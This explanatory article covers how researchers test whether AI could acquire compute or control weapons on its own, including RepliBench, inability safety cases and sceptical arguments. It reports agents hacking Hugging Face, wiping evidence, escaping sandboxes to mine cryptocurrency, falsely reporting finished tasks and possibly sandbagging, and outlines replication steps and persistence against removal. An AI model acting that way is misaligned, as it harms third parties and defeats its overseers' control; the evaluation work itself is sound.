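# Component-task evaluations and end-to-end demonstrations as evidence that AI could acquire compute or control weapons on its own

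## What is being tested, and what counts as doing the whole thing

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test whether language models can do dangerous things, including two that involve control over physical resources. One is acquiring compute (computing power), which means that an AI gets hold of computers, runs itself on them and keeps them, all without human help. The other is taking control of weapons, such as armed drones. Either would take many steps, and testers mostly examine the steps one at a time. A component task is a test of a single step, scored separately from the rest. An end-to-end demonstration is a run in which the AI completes every step in sequence, without a human doing or repairing any of them.

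By December 2026, models had completed whole chains of self-copying in laboratories, and agents had seized real machines without being told to. But nobody had documented an AI that acquired its own computers in the outside world and then kept control of them when people tried to remove it.

### How the testing began, and how a test runs

The method dates to 2023 and ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that has since become the independent nonprofit METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models could gather resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. They called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", and measured them because once a system had them, it might become much harder to put bounds on what else it could do. Autonomous replication, the narrower term,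 means that an AI obtains computing power, uses it to run working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help.

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs to run in a loop with tools, so it can take a step, see the result and take another. A model running this way is an agent. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, a memory and a way to plan and retry, is the scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks.

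One of the tasks, "Automatically restart agent", required the agent to set up its own program to restart after it had stopped. In a task like this, the scaffold first sends the model the assignment and a list of the available tools as text. The model replies with a command, perhaps one that lists the programs running on the server. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command. The model might write a short script that checks every minute whether the agent is still running, and register the script with the server's scheduler. If the script contains a mistake, the scaffold adds the error message to the text and the model can try to correct the mistake. At the end, the testers can stop the agent and check whether it restarts.

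Testers usually run such tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment that they build for the purpose and try to keep cut off from real systems. They simulate the parts of the outside world that a task involves. For example, in the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a collection of component tasks for replication, an agent signs up for an Amazon cloud account with simulated email and text-message checks.

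Models are erratic, and an agent that fails a task once may manage it on the next try. Many testers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has a pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, of about 52%. Pass@10 can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is. How much that matters depends on the consequences of failure. In a sandbox, a failed attempt only uses some computing time. On a real network, it may lock an account or alert the owner, preventing further attempts.

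The 2023 agents completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues still warned that their tests could not rule out the ability in near-future agents. They said the next generation of models, trained with perhaps a hundred times the effective compute, might have it, and that further training of the existing models might be enough to produce much more competent agents.

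That last worry is about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance on a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model did on a test and how it could do with better prompting, tools, budget or training. The models of 2023 are long obsolete, but every test failure since then has raised the same question of whether the model could have passed with better elicitation.

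### The steps of acquiring compute

An AI that set out to acquire and keep computing power would have to get through roughly five things:

1. **Getting money or credentials.** It could earn money, talk people out of it, or steal logins that make money unnecessary.
2. **Getting machines.** It could rent servers or break into them.
3. **Installing a working model.** This takes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the software to run them, and hardware with enough memory.
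4. **Keeping it running.** Bills fall due, programs crash, passwords expire.
5. **Surviving attempts to remove it.** Owners, cloud companies and police can all respond.

The steps don't have to happen in a fixed order, and one success can cover several of them. Human criminals, for example, already use stolen credentials to get computing power. In 2026 the security company Mandiant handled several cases in which attackers broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' computing and AI quotas, and the fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

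Researchers disagree, mostly without saying so, about where the chain ends. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent receives a single prompt to break into a server, extract login credentials and put a full copy of the model and its scaffold on the machine. The chain is complete when the copy answers requests, so the run covers only the part of the list above from stolen credentials to a working installation. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) include persistence in the definition of self-replication in their benchmark, *SOCK*, and grade models separately on making copies and on having the copying last. The AI Security Institute also counts persistence, including evading a return to human control, among the abilities that replication requires. Under the shorter definition, a laboratory can truthfully report a complete chain even if nobody has ever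 tried to switch its model off.

There is a similar dispute about what counts as an installed model. Michael Bailey, who studies computer worms and botnets (networks of hijacked devices) at Georgia Tech, objected to the word "self-replicating" for experiments that Anthropic published in October 2026. The experiments used sharding, in which several devices each hold a piece of the model. Bailey told Engadget, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), that this was "not full propagation", since a classic worm puts an exact copy of itself on every machine. His point seems right about worms, but it matters less for whether an AI can hold computing power. A model spread over ten devices still works if it answers, though it is more fragile because losing a device may break it.

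An AI might also never leave its developer's data centre. A rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them, can exist inside the company that made the model. The hardware is already there, and often the weights are too, so most of the difficulty lies in starting unauthorised processes and avoiding detection.

### The steps of controlling weapons

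Controlling weapons divides less neatly into component tasks than acquiring compute does. An AI would first need access to a control system, either by breaking in or because a military had connected it. It would have to learn which commands the system accepts, what its sensors report and how quickly it responds. Its commands would have to work in wind, under jamming and against a moving target. It would also have to keep the owners from regaining control, though they could change the passwords, jam the radio link or stop delivering batteries and ammunition.

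Military planners have their own breakdown of an attack, the kill chain, which Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives as "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Finding means establishing who or what a target is, and fixing means establishing where it is and when. The kill chain describes a force that already has its weapons. All six stages are part of giving effective commands, and none covers getting access to the weapons or resisting their owners.

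In one of Anthropic's tests, a model writes flight software for a simulated drone that starts each launch in the air, with the target marked in the first camera frame. A high score is evidence of skill at the "engage" stage, but it doesn't show whether the model could have obtained the drone. Some real weapons also automate this stage. On current Ukrainian attack drones, as Anthropic describes them, the operator locks the target and the drone uses onboard machine vision to fly the last few hundred metres. The human operator still provides the access and chooses the target.

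### Three questions inside "end to end in the wild"

Sceptics of component tasks often ask for a demonstration "end to end in the wild". This phrase combines three questions that can have different answers.

Whether an AI did one step or the whole chain depends partly on who planned the chain. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tested five models on a chain of nine tasks laid out by human experts, with one attempt each, and three of the models completed all nine. Results varied more when the models drew up their own task lists. Agents pursued irrelevant subgoals, or gave up when a prerequisite only seemed to have failed. Working out what to do next is part of the whole job, so completing a chain that humans planned is closer to completing a series of component tasks than it looks.

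Runs also differ in the systems they take place on. "In the wild" means on real systems whose owners have not set them up for the test or agreed to it. The boundary should be clear, but in practice a run that begins as a test can end up in the wild. In 2026 the AI Security Institute discovered that agents it was testing had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence, and that some of this activity had reached real people and organisations (Fortune, 2026).

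Finally, tests differ in whether anyone told the AI to do the task. Researchers separate capability, what a system can do if it tries, from propensity, what it tends to try. If researchers instruct an agent to copy itself, the run is evidence only about its capability. If the agent copies itself without being told to, the run is evidence of both. If it was not told to and does not copy itself, the run shows little about its capability, since it may not have tried.

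Cases also differ in how directly the agents were instructed to do what they did. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gives agents ordinary operating goals on a test cluster, such as balancing the load between servers, and tracks whether they start extra copies of themselves to meet those goals. The behavior was further from any instruction in a case that Live Science recounts in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. According to scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The behavior was further still from instruction in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, assigned to solve cybersecurity exercises, attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number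 of agents that took part at about 700.

Criminals' use of agents contrasts with the events of July. Help Net Security reported that Google's analysts found a server running exploit_agent, a system that compares web software before and after a security patch, works out the flaw, writes an attack and launches it without human involvement. The system attacks real victims, as its owners intended. It completes the whole sequence from patch to attack, but that sequence is only one step in acquiring compute.

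Sorting one example of each kind by these questions gives the following table, in which "whole chain" means whole as the experimenters drew it.

| Conditions | Part of the chain | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Test system, instructed | Kinniment and colleagues | *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* |
| Test system, uninstructed | *Dive into the Agent Matrix* | No clear case |
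| Real system, instructed | exploit_agent | No confirmed case |
| Real system, uninstructed | The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | No confirmed case |

### Whether any AI already sustains itself

Several people have announced systems that would fill one of these gaps. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen introduced Automaton, an agent that starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, must pay for its own servers and can use any profit to fund copies of itself. Pplware reports in *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* that Wen says it earns its existence and replicates without a human. A design that permits replication does not show that any agents have made enough money to do it.

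The newest claim dates from late November. A developer who goes by Vechen told an agent running Google's Gemini 4 Neon that its owner had died and that it needed nobody's permission. By Vechen's account, retold in the OhmyNews article *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, the agent opened a cryptocurrency wallet, launched about 40 subordinate agents, entered online contests for AIs and won roughly $5 in 30 hours. Vechen concluded that the agent no longer needed humans, but it ran on an AI subscription and software that Vechen had set up, and it stopped when Vechen cut its internet and cloud connections. Measured against the five steps, it earned a little money but did not survive the only attempt to remove it.

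Money looks like an obstacle in other trials as well. Agents on the platform iLands must pay for their own computing, and by September, 173 had gone dormant because they had run out of funds, as Dagens PS reported in *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*. In July, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* described giving an OpenAI model a live iPhone app, a bank account and a computer for 24 hours. The model earned no revenue and lost $447. Newer models may do better, and an agent that resorted to theft would not need customers.

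Specialists who track intrusions say the complete case has not happened yet. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) writes that AI agents have already broken into systems and out of containment, but describes full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near. When outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. Investigators and the companies traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

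The absence of a known case is decent evidence against anything large or clumsy, but weaker evidence against something small and quiet. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19.

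## The view that component results are grounds for acting early

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and several AI developers think that results on component tasks are reason enough for companies and governments to start preparing for autonomous replication before anyone has seen a complete case of it. They reason that a model that can't do the individual steps can't complete the whole process, though they don't claim that a model that can do every step could complete it. While models fail important steps, the danger is probably some way off. Once models stop failing them, a developer needs some other reason to think its model is safe.

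Testing the whole chain on real systems would give stronger evidence, but the agent would have to get money, take over machines and resist removal. If it succeeded, the testers would have caused the accident they were trying to predict. Much of the test would also be illegal. Breaking into a stranger's server and opening an account with forged identity papers are crimes in most countries, and a research purpose doesn't generally excuse either. The owners' consent would make the test legal, but it would then no longer take place in the wild.

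Sandboxes can leak information to the agents inside them. In April 2026 AISI described how it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Later that year, AISI tightened the security of its tests after agents in one of them had acted against real people.

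Waiting is also risky. AISI thinks replication may be especially hard to reverse, and security measures and laws take time to put in place. More thorough tests are slow as well. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biology, and found that more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

### RepliBench

AISI published RepliBench, a set of component tasks for autonomous replication, in April 2025. It developed the tasks using a modified form of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to study accidents. Engineers put the accident at the top of a diagram, write the events that could cause it below, and keep dividing those events until they reach something they can measure. AISI put autonomous replication at the top, identified four abilities it requires, and divided these into 20 families of tasks. AISI gives the number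 of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another.

| Ability | An example task | How the models of early 2025 did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Pass an identity check with a fabricated selfie and ID card | Good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency; all failed the identity check |
| Obtaining model weights | Copy a model's weights to another server past security of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
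| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on another machine that can then do the same | Struggled to set up robust copies from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Struggled to keep lasting access |

AISI tested seven leading models, simulating outside services where it could. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. Pass@10 is a generous standard, but that is appropriate if the aim is to show that a model can't do something, because the test should then give the model every chance to succeed.

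Models failed mainly at a few tasks. In the identity check, they often drew a crude ID card with simple graphics code. AISI expected them to improve quickly at this because better image generators had come out since the test. Some models persuaded simulated people to give them money. But lasting deployments and realistic defences around the weights remained obstacles, and AISI concluded that current models posed no immediate threat of replicating on their own.

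Some failures had causes other than a lack of ability. Some models reported finishing a task without having done anything. Others identified the environment as simulated and refused to go on, or skipped parts that looked ethically dubious. The scores don't distinguish a model that declines to forge an ID card from one that is unable to.

### What AISI has found since

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. These are success rates on part of the benchmark, so they can't be compared directly with the pass@10 figures from April. The pattern across the abilities had hardly changed, with the top models doing best at getting money and compute, and worst at installing copies and keeping access.

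AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. The British government nevertheless presented the results as a reason for vigilance. Its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, noted that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the tests, but called it essential to track the early signs now.

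As of late October 2026, AISI had posted no newer RepliBench scores on its blog, but its 2026 hacking results bear on one of the steps, getting machines by breaking into them. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a multi-stage attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's May results for a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. These results are end-to-end demonstrations of network intrusion on test systems, but they are strong evidence on only one component of acquiring compute.

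Progress was also faster than AISI had estimated. In November 2025 it thought models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and that spring two models beat even the faster trend.

This record is fairly good evidence that component tests can work as an early warning. When AISI released RepliBench, it wrote that models' inability to replicate might not last, given the pace of improvement. The next year, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that agents had broken into test systems and made working copies of themselves. People who waited for that demonstration before starting on defences lost about a year of preparation.

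### The inability argument

The safety case is a standard way for safety engineers to judge from test results whether to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), drawing on the engineering literature, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the simplest version for AI, in which the developer argues that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

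*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out this inability argument in detail for cyberattacks. The developer starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into specific scenarios. In one, a person with technical skills but no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks that are easier to run than the real attack but call on the same skills, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. Finally, the developer sets a threshold, such as the performance of a cybersecurity apprentice, and shows that the person and the model together stay below it.

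They begin with the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a harder one. Their template covers people who use AI to attack, and they leave AI acting on its own to later research. RepliBench extends the same reasoning to replication. If R stands for replicating and T₁ to Tₙ for the component tasks, the argument is

R requires T₁ and T₂ and … and Tₙ; the model fails some Tᵢ; therefore the model cannot do R.

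The logic is valid in only one direction, so passing every T does not establish R. The argument's strength depends on two premises.

One premise is that the decomposition is complete. Only a missing route threatens the conclusion, because a model could use it to avoid the step it failed. If the testers left out a step instead, a model that fails another unavoidable step still can't finish. Every model in RepliBench failed the identity check, but an agent with stolen cloud credentials, or one that found a host with laxer rules, would never face that check. Failing it is reassuring only if the agent also fails at the other ways of getting machines. Goemans and colleagues think completeness is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases, and they assume it at some points in their template.

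The other premise is that the test drew out the model's full ability. According to Goemans and colleagues, this can fail if the testers did not try hard enough or if the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of sandbagging and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search would have missed a model that kept such reasoning out of its written thoughts.

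METR made its own inability argument in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It treats "rogue replication", which includes evading shutdown, as one of two main precursors of an AI takeover. METR measured the model's time horizon rather than dividing replication into steps. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was 2 hours 42 minutes. Extending the past trend on pessimistic assumptions, METR projected a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too short for an AI to acquire resources and defend them against fraud teams and police.

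METR used the benchmark as a rough ceiling on what agents could do because it had found that they usually do worse in messy real settings. Earlier agents, for example, could solve hour-long programming tasks but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Treating the benchmark as a ceiling also depended partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve performance. METR did not verify this. The ceiling soon became hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to solving all of them.

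### How much a pass or a fail should change someone's mind

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why people who hold this view put more weight on failures than on passes. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model can complete the whole chain. A model that can has a 95% chance of passing the component tests, and one that can't still has a 40% chance, since the steps are easier one at a time and in a simulation.

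By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model can do the chain after a pass is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 11%

and after a fail it is

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.4%.

A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and a fail divides them by 0.60/0.05, or 12. Failure is the stronger evidence because capable models rarely fail these tests, while incapable models often pass them. The table shows how changing either rate changes the result from the same 5% starting point.

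| Kind of test | Pass rate if it can do the chain | Pass rate if it can't | Chance it can, after a pass | Chance it can, after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 40% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Misses much of the model's ability | 60% | 40% | 7% | 3.4% |
| Nearly as demanding as the real chain | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| So easy that almost every model passes | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

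The second row shows what happens when a premise of the inability argument is false. If the testers gave the model poor tools or overlooked a route it could have taken, capable models fail too, and a fail is no longer reassuring. The third row supports using harder and more realistic tests, because they make a pass informative. The last row resembles the position of a developer that keeps using an old test and learns almost nothing from a pass.

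If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is greater than C/L. Here the chance of the loss is taken to be the chance that the model can do the chain, which is pessimistic because the model might never try. A pass raises that chance from 5% to 11%, which is enough to justify a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. A precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss is worth taking before anyone runs a test, and only a fail, which lowers the chance to 0.4%, would justify dropping it. Since an AI that nobody could remove might do enormous damage, holders of the view think that many precautions cost this little relative to the loss.

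### What developers rely on now

Developers wrote this reasoning into their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to applying stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. For autonomy, Anthropic used a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

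The thresholds became difficult to apply as models improved. One of them, AI R&D-4, concerned models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling that out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic also published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work.

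Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy and described a "zone of ambiguity", with biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. The made-up 11% likewise doesn't strongly support either conclusion.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, does not include autonomous replication among its four thresholds. The closest threshold covers misaligned AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. Anthropic expects that a developer's safety argument may at first rely heavily on the limits of what its models can do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably add restrictions on what models can reach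 inside the company, monitoring of what they do, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

Goemans and colleagues had named these alternatives in 2024: a control argument, that the safeguards around the model prevent it from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument, that the model could do harm but won't. AISI's work has moved the same way. In 2026 it tested the monitors that AI companies use internally and measured how often models in simulations launch attacks that nobody asked for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched such attacks more often than the company's earlier models, which weakens a trustworthiness argument.

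Some safety arguments still rest on what models can't do, but they now concern harder abilities. Anthropic treats tests showing that a model can't carry out sabotage unnoticed as evidence of safety. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust.

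Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade rival companies and governments to act too. Anthropic says this mostly didn't happen. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, but it had only a weak case to present to others. It gave this as one reason for the rewrite, which dropped the commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did.

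## The view that only performance under real conditions counts

Rival companies had a respectable reason not to be persuaded by Anthropic's weak case. An AI that succeeds in a sandbox has not yet faced a real fraud team, cloud company or police force, and sceptics argue that only its performance against them counts. Taken strictly, this view would accept only an end-to-end demonstration under real conditions. Most of the researchers who make the best arguments for it don't go that far. Some want better tests, others want more spending on defences, and a few work at AISI.

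### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the underlying problem long before AI researchers did. They can't measure intelligence directly, as they can height, so they use a test and then have to show that it measures intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about what the test's designers wanted to measure.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2024 or earlier and cover abilities such as reasoning and coding, so the figures don't describe tests like RepliBench, but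 the same standards apply to those tests.

Replication tests only partly meet those standards. A test has content validity if it covers every important part of an ability, and AISI worked towards that with its fault tree. A test has ecological validity if it resembles the real setting, and sandboxes are weaker in this respect. An agent that opens a simulated cloud account goes through the sign-up steps, but no fraud analyst looks at the account a week later. Predictive validity, which means that scores forecast later performance, can't be assessed yet because too few AIs have tried to sustain themselves in the wild to compare their scores with the outcomes.

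Small design choices can make a test score a poor predictor of real performance. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that people can handle on paper, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model calculates with large ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a more harmful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Epic's software for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal testing, then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its predictions in the test data could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

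Statisticians can catch some of these faults by comparing tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Different tests of one ability should agree (convergent validity), and their scores should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If RepliBench, AISI's cyber ranges and the self-copying experiments all measure the ability to take and hold computers, models should rank similarly on all three, and their ranking on a mathematics test should differ more. Even if the tests agreed, the sceptic's main worry would remain, because every sandbox leaves out real owners trying to get their machines back, and comparing sandboxes can't reveal an omission they share.

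Realistic tests can become outdated because real conditions change, often faster than testers can build new tests. A perfect replica of the fraud checks used in 2025 would measure an agent's chances only against those checks. Developers have since begun running agents in large groups, and a test that runs one agent at a time can't measure what a group might do, such as the 700 agents that acted together in July 2026.

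A realistic test can also reproduce the wrong setting. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models in the July attack were running without the safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that protect OpenAI's public products. A test that copied those products would have missed the conditions of the attack. So a sandbox can make a task too hard as well as too easy, and the validity objection alone doesn't show which error is larger.

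### A trial in a biology laboratory

Researchers have measured the gap between test scores and real results in biology, where leading models outperform experts on written tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

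| People completing the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The results differed by one person, four against five, which is well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). Participants with access to models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

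The trial is weak evidence that the models were useless. So few people finished in either group that, if the models had truly doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. It is better evidence that people overestimate how much a model with good test scores will help in practice. Experts and forecasters expected the models to more than double the completion rate, and they also expected far more people to finish without them. But the researchers greatly underestimated how easy it would be for beginners to grow cells.

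The trial is only an analogy for an AI acquiring compute, because the models gave advice and people did the work by hand. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because video conveys manual technique better than text does. An agent can rent a server without manual work. It can also try its own ideas and read the error messages, while a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer from a chatbot. However, nobody in the laboratory was trying to stop the participants, whereas the owner of a stolen server would try to stop the agent.

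The trial didn't test a whole chain of tasks either. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately rather than as one workflow. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result also became dated quickly, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the participants were still working.

### Defenders and institutions

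Narayanan and Kapoor think that test scores mislead people about how dangerous AI is for the same reason they mislead people about how useful it is. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that GPT-4's reported top-10% score on the American bar exam is weak evidence that it can practise law. They see a "capability-reliability gap" between a method that works in a test and a system that works in the world, and self-driving cars took more than two decades to close it. Mistakes on real roads can have serious consequences, so companies could expand their trials only slowly.

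Institutions add a further delay, because they hand consequential decisions to a system only after it has done well at lesser ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a more important job. An AI that escaped and copied itself would also meet defences built against human attackers. Companies already have email filters, browser protections and staff training against phishing, for example, and none of these depends on controlling the AI that wrote the email.

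The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this picture relies on the most careful organisations, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the group describes as untested. The company took Grok down briefly, then put it back into use. The group also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a serious gap when assessing whether AI could control weapons, because an army at war may not wait for a system to prove itself on lesser tasks.

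The events of 2026 challenged the institutional argument more than any essay had. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, so they had access to powerful computers before any customer had decided to trust them. In their reply that September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast hacking abilities could improve.

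Narayanan and Kapoor still defend the argument. They write that known safeguards around the models would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI hadn't used them. They conclude that more money should go into such safeguards and into defences against particular dangers such as hacking. That seems reasonable as policy, but the unused safeguards weaken the case for discounting test results because defences exist, since real conditions include defenders who forget to turn them on. An agent that fails against a well-run network can search for badly run ones and may succeed against the worst it finds.

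### Competing for computers

Another argument, which circulates mostly in online debate, grants that an AI might escape and then asks how it would pay its bills. Large models need expensive hardware. An AI that rents a server earns some amount v per hour from using it, pays a rent p, and bears an extra cost h for hiding what it is. It can keep going only if

v ≥ p + h.

The rent for compute depends on what other customers will pay, which depends on what they can earn. Those customers include companies and governments that have equal or stronger models, bulk discounts and legal bank accounts, and have no need to hide. Competition among them pushes the rent up towards their own earnings. A fugitive AI earns less and also has to cover the costs of hiding, so it can't cover the rent.

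On this argument, an AI's ability relative to its competitors matters more than its absolute ability. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have made a fortune, since nothing else could write nearly as well. A business that relied on GPT-3 today would fail, though the model would be just as capable. A sandbox score measures only the model, so it could keep rising while the model's chances of supporting itself stayed flat or fell.

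The small losses in the trials with live apps and self-funding agents fit this argument, but the argument is more limited than it may seem. Competition would make it hard for an escaped AI to grow rich, though a few copies might still survive on thin margins. To rent a server, the AI would only have to outbid the customer who barely finds it worth the price, not the best-funded users, and it would have no wages to pay.

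Theft changes the calculation more, because an AI on a stolen machine pays no rent and p drops out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most cybercriminals find it harder to make money from an intrusion than to break in. An AI trying to acquire computing power would not face that problem, because it could use a hijacked server directly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar claim about the July events, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, saying that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to the agents.

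Stolen machines have a different cost, which is that their owners take them back. Suppose a hijacked machine lasts L days on average and each working copy seizes s new machines per day. Over its life, a copy then produces s × L others, and the population grows only if

s × L > 1.

If hijacked machines last ten days, each copy of the AI has to take over more than one new machine every ten days to spread, and twice as many if defenders find them in five. As in the economic argument, the AI would face better-funded rivals. Here they are security teams, who can use strong models to hunt for intruders, and criminals who want the same machines. A large theft is also conspicuous. The hijacked cloud accounts that Mandiant investigated ran up charges that somebody would eventually notice. Theft therefore answers the point about prices, but the AI would still have to evade detection and replace the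 machines it loses, which few sandbox tests measure.

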